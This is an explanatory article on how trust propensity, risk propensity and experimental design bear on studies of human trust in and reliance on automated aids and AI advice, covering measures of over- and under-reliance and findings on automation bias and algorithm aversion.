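# Trust propensity and risk propensity in experiments on trust calibration between people and automated systems

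## What are trust, reliance and calibration, and where do personal traits come in?

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts or relies on an automated system and how well the system deserves it. Psychologists and engineers have studied it with autopilots, factory controllers, self-driving cars and, more recently, AI systems that give advice. Most of their studies are experiments in which people do a task with a system's help, and the experimenter changes what the system does or says to test whether this affects their trust or reliance. But participants already differ before they use the system. Trust propensity is a person's fairly stable readiness to trust before knowing anything about the system. Risk propensity is a person's fairly stable willingness to take risks. Either trait may affect what a participant does, regardless of how the system behaves.

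A hypothetical experiment can illustrate these terms. Forty people check images with the help of an aid, a program that gives a verdict on each image and is right 80% of the time. For twenty of them, the aid adds a note when its confidence in a verdict is low. The other twenty use an equally accurate aid that never adds notes. Everyone may follow or overrule the verdicts, and the experimenter wants to know whether the notes change people's trust in the aid.

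### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives one of the field's two standard definitions of trust. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in "a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The agent can be a machine or another person. Reliance is what the person then does, such as accepting the aid's verdict or leaving the autopilot on. Lee and See relate the two using a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude (here, trust), the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour (here, reliance) if circumstances allow.

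Trust and reliance often don't match. An operator may trust an automated controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on a system without trusting it. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) point out in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* that time pressure or social conformity can produce behaviour that only looks trusting. For example, a participant who wants to finish quickly may repeatedly accept an aid's verdicts without trusting it.

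The rival definition comes from workplace research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the trustor (the one who trusts), whether or not the trustor can monitor them. This is closer to an intention than an attitude. In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) try to reconcile the two definitions using the example of a driver who praises the navigation system but takes the usual road anyway. On their account, Lee and See's attitude is what Mayer and colleagues call perceived trustworthiness, and people weigh it against perceived risk to arrive at a willingness to rely. This doesn't fully match Mayer and colleagues' model, in which people weigh risk after trust, not as part of it. But what the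 driver says and which route the driver takes are clearly separate data, so researchers can't use a measure of one as a measure of the other.

Trustworthiness belongs to the other side of the relationship: it is how well the system in fact deserves trust on a given task. Mayer and colleagues name three grounds on which people judge it:

- Ability is skill within a particular domain. A brilliant analyst may be hopeless with customers, so the question "do you trust them?" needs the addition "to do what?"
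- Benevolence is wanting to do the trustor good, profit aside.
- Integrity is keeping to principles that the trustor finds acceptable.

These need adapting before they apply to machines, because Mayer and colleagues had in mind a party whom the trustor sees as acting of its own volition. Lee and See's counterparts are performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that). The image aid's 80% describes its performance. A note expressing doubt probably also gives the user some information about process.

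Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the system's capabilities. Lee and See call trust that exceeds those capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also define resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the system as a whole. If the image aid is right about 80% of the time, someone who trusts it "about 80%" on every image is well calibrated overall, but their trust has no specificity. They will be as confident on the images it gets wrong as on the rest. Notes of doubt could help if they appeared on those images.

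Schlicker and colleagues find that "calibrated" is used in three ways: a match between actual and perceived trustworthiness, a match between some system characteristic and trust, and correct behaviour, where the person accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. They also distinguish accurate judgements from justified ones. For example, if the aid judges an image wrongly and nothing on the screen hints at the error, a participant who relies on its answer has made an inaccurate but justified judgement.

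The usual terms for the behavioural failures come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring a system properly. Disuse is neglect or under-use, and false alarms are a common cause of it. (A third term, "abuse", applies to designers and managers who automate a job without regard to the effect on the people left in it.) Lee and See describe cases of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. In the image experiment, over-reliance means accepting the aid's verdict when the aid is wrong or worse than the participant, and under-reliance means overruling it when the aid is right or better.

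### How propensity turns into action

Mayer and colleagues' model gives the order of these events and shows where a personal trait can affect them. One example is a participant who is about to start using the image aid.

Before the first image, the participant has no information about the system, so trust depends on propensity. Mayer and colleagues' first proposition is that people with higher propensity trust more before they have information about the trustee (the party to be trusted). Baer, Matta and colleagues (2018) give the example of an employee who has just met a new coworker and has no "data" on them.

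As evidence comes in, the participant forms a view of the aid's ability, benevolence and integrity. Trust still depends on propensity (*P*), but now also on these three judgments, so *T* = *f*(*A*, *B*, *I*, *P*). Propensity can also strengthen the effect of the evidence, which makes it a moderator, a characteristic that changes the size or direction of another effect. Mayer and colleagues imagine a capable manager of doubtful integrity who is very good to one employee. They think whether the employee trusts the manager depends partly on the employee's propensity to trust.

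The participant then compares trust, *T*, with the perceived risk of the act, *R*, and acts if *T* exceeds *R* but otherwise holds back. Mayer and colleagues define *R* unusually narrowly, as the person's beliefs about likely gains and losses *apart from* anything to do with this particular trustee. This keeps doubts about the aid from counting twice, as both low trust and high risk.

They call the act itself "risk taking in relationship". When the trustee is a machine, this act is reliance. Its outcome affects how the person sees the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity, and therefore how much the person trusts it next time, but it doesn't change the person's propensity.

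An experiment in *Do you still trust me?* (Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues, 2020) illustrates that last step. Forty-nine students each lent money over six rounds to a partner who ran a virtual maze and promised to pay back the loan plus half the earnings. The partner kept the promise for three rounds, paid back too little for two, and kept it again in the last. The students' trust ratings rose by 0.27 points a round at first and fell by 1.06 after the first broken promise.

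The model makes the order of steps clear, but Mayer and colleagues don't specify the form of *f* or a common scale on which a person could compare trust with risk. Schlicker and colleagues object that the step from perceived trustworthiness to trust is left unexplained, and they propose a threshold. A person comes to trust once they have accumulated enough favourable evidence, and a high trust propensity lowers the amount they need. A second threshold, which varies with the stakes, determines whether they act on that trust. On this account, two participants can form the same opinion of the image aid while only one is ready to trust it.

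### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

Mayer and colleagues wrote about trust in coworkers and bosses. For trust in automation, many researchers use Hoff and Bashir's 2015 model, which sorts variation in trust by its source. As Gibson and colleagues summarise it, dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, situational trust varies with the specific context, and learned trust comes from past or present experience with the system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes the two parts of learned trust: initial learned trust, which a person has before the interaction begins, and dynamic learned trust, which forms during it.

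The forty image-checkers would show all of this within an hour. Some arrive inclined to trust software in general (dispositional trust). One is tired that day and unsure of their own judgment (situational trust). All have read in the instructions that the aid is right 80% of the time, which gives them some initial learned trust, and by the thirtieth image each has formed their own opinion of how good it is.

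Hoff and Bashir's dispositional trust is the same idea as Mayer and colleagues' trust propensity, except that it is a tendency to trust automation rather than people. Schlicker and colleagues warn against inferring one from the other. Dispositional trust is stable, but *Remotely seeing is believing* (2026) allows that long experience can shift it. The two models agree on when the trait matters most. Gibson and colleagues report that dispositional trust has the most influence before people have used the system, and that in earlier work it affected how trustworthy people found the automation at first but not after extended exposure. The trait may therefore affect results much more in an experiment where people see ten images than in one where they see five hundred.

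The models differ in where they place risk. Mayer and colleagues include it only at the point where the person decides whether to act, so higher stakes can reduce reliance without changing trust. Pearson et al. (2016) instead treat perceived risk, along with workload, as a situational influence on trust itself. Theory alone won't settle which account is right. *Trust in AI Revisited* (2026) describes the frameworks that AI research adopted from automation research as still mostly theoretical and insufficiently validated.

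### Four things called risk

Some of the disagreement is verbal, because "risk" does four jobs in this literature.

| Term | What it is | In the image experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stakes | What a person stands to gain or lose | The money a participant forfeits for each wrong answer |
| Perceived risk | How risky a person judges this situation to be | One participant thinks the forfeit serious, another shrugs |
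| Risk propensity | A person's fairly stable willingness to take risks | What each participant brought along that morning |
| Risk-taking | An act that exposes a person to loss | Accepting a verdict without looking at the image |

The experimenter sets the stakes but can only influence perceived risk, which Mayer and colleagues note also depends on factors such as how familiar the problem is. Risk-taking need not involve trust. Their example is a farmer who plants a crop and hopes for rain, taking a risk on the weather with no other party to be vulnerable to. Trust alone also involves no risk, because holding an attitude does not expose a person to harm.

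Risk propensity is the hardest of the four to place. Mayer and colleagues leave it out of their model and mention it only to contrast it with trust propensity. They cite the management scholars Sitkin and Pablo, who thought it depended partly on the situation and on how a person's earlier gambles had turned out. If so, it is less of a trait than its name suggests.

Wisniewski and colleagues describe several ways that risk tolerance can affect reliance. Low tolerance for risk can make relying on the system look worse, make doing without it look worse, or change how a person weighs the two. In one of their examples, a driver judges the navigation system quite accurately but, out of risk aversion, still follows it when staying on the usual road would have been better. So it isn't obvious whether risk aversion should increase or decrease reliance. A cautious image-checker might refuse to rely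 on an aid that is wrong one time in five, or might refuse to overrule it based on their own eyesight.

### Conditions, assignment and covariates

The image experiment has two conditions, or versions, one where the aid adds notes and one where it doesn't. Whether the aid adds notes is the agent behaviour, which the experimenter varies while everything else should stay the same. Real studies often have more conditions. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, ran two driving-simulator studies of trust in automated cars. One varied only whether the system malfunctioned, so it had two groups. The other also varied the system's transparency, so it had four groups, one for each combination.

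Random assignment means that chance alone decides who goes into which condition. For example, the experimenter might shuffle a list of forty names and give the first twenty people an aid with notes about its uncertainty. If participants chose for themselves, wary people might prefer the aid with the notes, and the experimenter would be comparing different kinds of people as well as different aids. Random assignment prevents this self-selection and makes the groups alike on average over many repetitions, but any single shuffle may still put more people who trust readily in one group.

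In a between-subjects design like this one, each person experiences only one condition, whereas in a within-subjects design each person experiences all of them. If this study were within-subjects, all forty participants would work with both aids, and the experimenter would compare each person's responses to the two. A person's trust propensity would be much the same on both sides of that comparison. However, experience with one aid can affect the reaction to the next, as one would expect from Mayer and colleagues' feedback loop. Many studies mix the two designs. Gibson and colleagues randomly assigned each student either a human partner or a small humanoid robot, a between-subjects comparison, and measured trust after every round, which also allowed comparisons within each student.

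A covariate is a characteristic that the experimenter measures before the treatment and includes in the analysis. Trust propensity and risk propensity would be the obvious covariates here, and all forty people would fill in the questionnaires before they saw the aid. If they filled them in afterwards, half an hour with an aid that repeatedly reported uncertainty might change their answers about machines in general, and the scores would then reflect the aid as well as the person.

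## How can one tell whether someone relies on a machine too much or too little?

Calibration depends on both the person and the system, so measuring it requires information about both. According to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023), one of the earliest definitions, from the 1990s, described calibration as the relation between user reliance and system reliability. Researchers often record only how much participants trust the aid or how often they agree with it. If people with high trust propensity score higher on such a measure, it's still unclear whether they use the aid better or worse than others.

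### Trust ratings and agreement rates

In the most common questionnaire in research on trust in AI, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, people rate twelve statements about a system from 1 to 7. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested it on 1,485 people, who each watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One of the two systems behaved well and the other badly. The bad chatbot said that the sky was brown, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Mean trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, with a similar gap for the cars.

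Questionnaire scores clearly differ when systems differ greatly in trustworthiness, but the usual practice of combining all twelve answers into one score worked poorly. Jian and colleagues had treated distrust as the opposite of trust. Scharowski and colleagues found that a model with separate trust and distrust factors fitted the answers much better, although one of its fit statistics still missed the usual cut-off. The two scores correlated at −0.70, compared with about −0.95 in the original study. Scharowski and colleagues recommend averaging the seven trust items and the five distrust items separately. They acknowledge that the second factor could be an artefact of wording, since all the distrust items are negative statements.

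Even a sound questionnaire can't show whether someone's trust is too high. No point on a scale from 1 to 7 corresponds to an aid that is right 80% of the time, so nobody can say whether 4.57 was the right amount of trust in that chatbot. In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) propose a sorting game to avoid this problem. Players hand from 0 to 100% of the work to a robot that can manage 20, 50 or 80% of it, so reliance and capability are measured in the same units.

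Agreement is easier to count but has a similar gap. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of decisions that match the system's. Suppose a participant agrees with the image aid on 80 images out of 100, and the aid is right on 80. Although the two figures match, the participant may have accepted all 80 right verdicts, or 60 right ones and all 20 wrong ones. Some of the agreement may also be coincidental, because the participant would have given the same answer without the aid.

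### Answer, advice, answer again

An experimenter needs to know what a person would have answered alone to tell whether the machine's advice influenced the answer or just happened to match it. Experimenters can find this out with a design from research on human advisers, in which the participant answers, sees the advice, and answers again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used some version of this design.

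A participant's first answer, the AI's advice and the participant's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) name four of these and leave out the four in which the first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong. If a participant calls a review fake, the AI agrees and the participant repeats the answer, nobody can tell whether the participant relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

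| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Schemmer and colleagues turn these counts into two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = correct switches to the AI ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI right.
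- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct refusals to switch ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI wrong.

Someone who always takes the advice scores 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, while someone who never changes their answer scores the reverse. An ideal user would score 100% on both. Ten of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed instead use an older definition, which counts any wrong final answer given after wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person was wrong from the start. Two researchers could therefore report different rates of over-reliance from the same data.

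Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half the participants saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. Highlighting raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, while RSR stayed about the same (72% and 69%). So the explanations seem to have reduced under-reliance without adding much over-reliance, which a plain agreement rate could not have shown.

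They also derive a condition for the pair to do better than either partner alone, but it only guarantees that the pair beats the AI. The condition is that the images or reviews the person gets right by refusing wrong advice (RSR times the number of cases where only the person was right at first) must outnumber those the person gets wrong by refusing right advice (1 − RAIR times the number of cases where only the AI was right). For the pair to beat the person as well, switches from wrong to right must outnumber switches from right to wrong. With advice, the group without highlighting got 53.9% of reviews right, which was better than the AI's 50% on this selection but worse than the 55.5% the group had got right without advice.

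These ratios are hard to relate to a trait for two reasons. First, the denominators are small. Each participant judged 16 reviews, and the AI was wrong on eight. Since people were right on their own only slightly more than half the time, a typical RSR rests on four or five cases, and a single changed answer moves it by 20 points or more. Scores this noisy will hide all but strong correlations with trust propensity. Second, answering first may change how people treat the advice. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that participants anchored on their first answers, which would help explain the low RAIR. If so, the design makes people look less willing to take advice than they would be if the aid gave its advice first.

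### Sensitivity and bias

Someone might accept bad advice because they can't tell it from good advice (low sensitivity) or because they are ready to accept nearly anything (bias). Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these two reasons. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI advice by treating acceptance of correct advice as a hit and acceptance of incorrect advice as a false alarm.

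With *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate, the standard formulas are

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) for sensitivity, and

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] for bias,

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A *d′* of zero means that the person accepts right and wrong advice equally often. A negative *c* means a leaning towards acceptance. If a task has only two possible answers and the experimenter counts only disagreements, *H* is simply RAIR and *F* is 1 − RSR.

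Suppose the image aid contradicts a participant's first answer on 100 images and is right on 80 of them. Ana accepts 90% of its verdicts, whether they are right or wrong. Ben accepts 90% of the right verdicts and 40% of the wrong ones. Cal is as good as Ben at telling them apart but is more willing to accept advice in general.

| | Right verdicts accepted (of 80) | Wrong verdicts accepted (of 20) | Final answers right | *d′* | *c* |
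| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 72 | 18 | 74 | 0 | −1.28 |
| Ben | 72 | 8 | 84 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Cal | 77 | 12 | 85 | 1.53 | −1.02 |

Ana and Ben have the same RAIR, and their ten-image difference in final score comes entirely from the wrong verdicts.

Trust propensity contains no information about which verdicts are wrong, so the natural prediction is that it changes bias but not sensitivity, as in the step from Ben to Cal. Higher trust propensity would then reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance. Risk propensity, if it has any effect, should also change only bias, but the direction is less obvious. The prediction for trust propensity could fail if more trusting people also check less carefully, because they would then be worse at spotting errors.

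The example also shows why accuracy is a poor measure of such an effect. Cal accepts nine more verdicts than Ben but gets only one more image right, because the extra wrong verdicts Cal accepts nearly cancel out the extra correct ones.

Schemmer and colleagues' data fit the idea that trust works mainly through bias. Participants who rated the AI as more trustworthy had higher RAIR and lower RSR. Both effects were small, however, and the ratings were about this particular AI. Participants rated the AI after the task, so their own behaviour may have influenced the ratings.

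A change in how readily people follow advice can be mistaken for an improvement in how well they judge it. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on whether people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that people had become better at telling the two apart.

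Real users seem more stubborn than Ana, Ben and Cal. Berger and colleagues pooled over 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, on tasks from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted people, they adopted its advice only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own right answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. If these averages were one person's rates, *d′* would be about 0.4 and *c* about +0.6, meaning that the person distinguishes poorly between right and wrong advice and tends to refuse both. The AI was right in roughly 62% of the disagreements and people ended up right in about 52%, so they would have done better if they had always followed the AI.

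A tendency to accept or reject a machine's advice can be reasonable. An aid that is usually right deserves some benefit of the doubt, but less where a missed error would have very serious consequences. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, describe over-reliance as a standard of acceptance too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. They also note that researchers have to adjust rates of 0 or 1 before using the formulas. If a participant accepts no wrong advice, for example, *F* is zero and *z*(*F*) is infinite.

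### A benchmark for reliance

Ana accepted 18 wrong verdicts, which looks like over-reliance. Yet she would have got 80 images right instead of 74 if she had accepted all 100 verdicts, which suggests under-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to the same contradiction in published experiments. People helped by an AI often do worse than the AI alone, yet most of their losses come from accepting its wrong recommendations.

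Guo and colleagues resolve it by comparing people with an ideally rational decision-maker. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI, and then calculate four payoffs:

- The baseline is the payoff from always following the AI or always following the person's own first answers, whichever is better.
- The benchmark is what a rational decision-maker would earn by choosing between the two answers case by case, with all the information available.
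- The mis-reliant benchmark is what the same decision-maker would earn if forced to accept the AI's answer as often as the real person did, but free to choose in which cases.
- Behavioural performance is what the real person earned.

Reliance loss is the performance lost by accepting too many or too few recommendations, measured as the gap between the benchmark and the mis-reliant benchmark. Discrimination loss is the performance lost by accepting the wrong ones, measured as the gap between the mis-reliant benchmark and actual performance. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the distance from baseline to benchmark, so a loss of 1 equals everything the person could have gained from good case-by-case choices.

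Suppose first that a perfect judge could spot every error the aid makes on the 100 images. The benchmark is then 100 right answers and the baseline 80. Ben accepted 80 verdicts, which is the ideal number, so he has no reliance loss. His discrimination loss is 16 images, or 0.8 of the 20-image gap between baseline and benchmark. Ana accepted 90 verdicts. A perfect judge who had to accept 90 would have to accept ten wrong ones, so she loses ten images through her reliance level (0.5) and another 16 through poor discrimination (0.8).

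Now suppose that Ana has no way to detect the aid's errors. Her best policy is then to accept everything, so her 90% is too low. The same behaviour is over-reliance in the first case and under-reliance in the second, even though the aid is equally accurate in both. Before calling participants over-reliant, an experimenter therefore needs to know how many errors the aid made and how far participants could have detected them.

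Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI's help. They relied on the AI more than a rational decision-maker would have, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from consulting the human answers. The experiment was therefore badly suited to testing whether people and AI complement each other.

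The discrimination loss may be overstated. When every case is a unique text, researchers can't use repeated cases to estimate how often the AI is right on that kind of text. The main analysis therefore gives the rational decision-maker hindsight about the outcomes in the data, which makes real people look worse by comparison. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held under a coarser method that errs in the other direction.

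### When behaviour changes and rated trust does not

People's ratings of their own reliance on a machine only partly match their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between self-reported reliance and how often people followed the AI's advice, so the self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

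Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found a sharper split. Participants judged whether images contained more blue or orange squares, which appeared in a 51 to 49 ratio, and could change their answer after seeing an automated aid's recommendation. Over six blocks of 50 images, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Every ten images, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system."

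Among the 80 people in the analysis, rated trust stayed flat in both groups. Holland and colleagues defined dependence as the share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer. Dependence tended to rise with reliability in one group and fall in the other. The difference between these trends was significant, although neither trend was significant alone.

Some of the change may be arithmetic, because the switch rate doesn't account for whether the advice was right, so it doesn't necessarily show that people sensed the aid's quality without being able to report it. As an aid becomes more reliable, the person is wrong in a growing share of their disagreements. Imagine participants who are right 70% of the time alone and who, however reliable the aid is, accept 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice when it contradicts them, as in Berger and colleagues' data. If their errors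 are unrelated to the aid's, they will switch in about 24% of disagreements with a 50% reliable aid and 34% with a perfect one. That difference is close to the size of the trends in the experiment, and it would appear even if nobody's attitude or habits changed. Separate switch rates for right and wrong advice would show whether this happened.

Conversely, Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system improved the calibration of users' confidence in it but hardly affected their willingness to take its advice. An experimenter who finds that trust propensity predicts trust ratings therefore can't assume that it also predicts reliance, or vice versa.

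### The need for an answer key

All of these methods need a list of right answers to identify over-reliance or under-reliance. In the hotel-review experiments, it was known which reviews were fake because the researchers who built the collection had paid people to write them. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, but arrest records are an indirect and incomplete measure of crime. When people ask a machine whether to change jobs or how to word an apology, there may be no right answers to compare against. Researchers can still measure trust and count how often people follow the advice, but they can't say whether either is too high.

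## When do people over-rely or under-rely on automation?

In laboratory experiments on machine errors, the experimenter decides when the machine will fail, and so knows when people should rely on it. Since the early 1990s, such experiments have shown that people sometimes follow machines they should have checked and sometimes abandon machines that did better than they did. Which mistake they make depends a good deal on how busy they are and whether they see the machine's errors.

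### Complacency and automation bias

In this research, complacency is the behaviour of watching a machine less carefully than one should. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first evidence that it harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability detected its failures much less often than people whose routine had changing reliability.

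Workload also mattered. When people only had to watch the system, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. The participants in the main experiment were therefore probably shifting their attention away from the display that seemed to need it least. Returning the task to the operator from time to time prevents the problem, a finding that *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats as well established.

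Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking at the other evidence. It leads to omission errors, where the aid misses a problem and the person misses it too, and to commission errors, where the person follows a wrong instruction although other information contradicts it. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while monitoring a map and some gauges. Half also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the map and gauges were always right.

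Students with the automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not report, compared with 0.18 of the same six for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Only one of them followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Yet these students estimated afterwards that the aid was right about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They relied on it too much despite underestimating its accuracy, so a questionnaire alone would have suggested that the problem was too little trust.

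The aid also improved students' performance overall. On the 88 events where it worked, students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 83.0, compared with 71.9 for students without it. That gain of about 11 events outweighed the six or so they lost on the 12 events where it failed. At the same rates of gain and loss, the aid would have stopped improving overall performance once it failed on about one event in five. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but in a cockpit some are worse than others. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports that people without an aid outperformed people with one, which fits these results if it refers to the events on which the aid failed.

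Commission errors can occur when someone follows a wrong instruction without looking at the gauge, or looks at it and believes the aid anyway. A rule that forces people to look would help only in the first case. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried making airline pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this finding came from an analysis after the fact, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing cues that had not been there, so people's own reports of whether they checked may be unreliable.

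### Following a robot through smoke

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the best-known demonstration of over-reliance. An "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each of 42 volunteers, most of them students, to a conference room. In some cases it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. Then artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

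*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed a robot during an emergency evacuation, although half had seen it navigate badly minutes earlier. When the robot made obvious errors during the emergency itself, people began to question it, but some still followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

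Following the robot toward the dark room is hard to defend. It is easier to explain why people followed the robot elsewhere after seeing it make errors, because a robot that is bad at finding a conference room may still know where the fire exits are, and the familiar way out was full of smoke. The sample was also small. Even if all 13 people who saw the errors followed the robot, the true share of people who would refuse could be as high as about one in five. The researchers suspected that time pressure led people to see the robot as an authority figure. In their earlier simulations, which lacked a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

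### Losing confidence after an error

The simulations match the main research on under-reliance in that respect. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked at slides of terrain and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. They considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err. The explanation restored trust and increased reliance even when the aid didn't deserve it, so it reduced disuse without improving calibration.

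In the first of five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people played the role of an admissions officer and predicted how well business students would do relative to their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true results, some saw the model's forecasts and the results, some saw both sets of forecasts, and some had no practice round. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students.

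The model was the better choice in every condition of every study. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the student task, and nearly twice as large in two studies about airline passenger numbers. But participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This was true even of participants who had seen it outperform them, although the difference for that subgroup was not significant in one of the four comparisons.

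| Study 1: average confidence (1 to 5) | In the model | In own forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saw no forecasts | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Saw both sets of forecasts | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, because its forecasts were off by about 23 percentiles on average and few people would have guessed that the task was so hard. But participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw that their own were off by about 27, and their confidence in themselves barely changed. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. They see this as an important cause of algorithm aversion, their name for choosing a human forecaster over a better algorithm. Failures also outweighed successes in Gibson and colleagues' lending game, where the partner could be a human or a robot, so people don't give failures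 more weight only when they judge machines.

Self-confidence also affects whether people choose the model. In the second study, some participants earned a bonus for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than the usual 5. They were more confident in themselves than participants under other payment rules (3.20 against 2.67) and chose the model less often, though their confidence in the model was about the same. Making a task easier may therefore reduce reliance without changing people's confidence in the automation.

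False alarms can also lead to disuse. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley blame designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks, and an alarm detects 99% of faults but also sounds on 1% of normal checks. In 1,000 checks, it will give about one true alarm and ten false ones. Operators are therefore right to doubt each alarm, but ignoring them all would be disastrous if the fault is serious.

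Giving people some control over an algorithm can reduce their aversion to it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which people were more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. This greater use is an improvement when the algorithm is better than the person.

### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

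Logg, Minson and Moore reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In their experiments, people made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their estimate. They gave the advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than from a person. The tasks ranged from guessing a person's weight from a photograph to forecasting the popularity of songs.

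The findings known as algorithm appreciation (Logg and colleagues) and algorithm aversion (Dietvorst and colleagues) conflict less than those names suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants hadn't watched the algorithm fail, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also had more confidence in the model than in themselves before they saw it perform. Both teams also found that people's choices depended on the alternative to the algorithm. In Logg and colleagues' studies, the preference for the algorithm weakened when people chose between its estimate and their own. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, people seemed more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, though this compares separate experiments.

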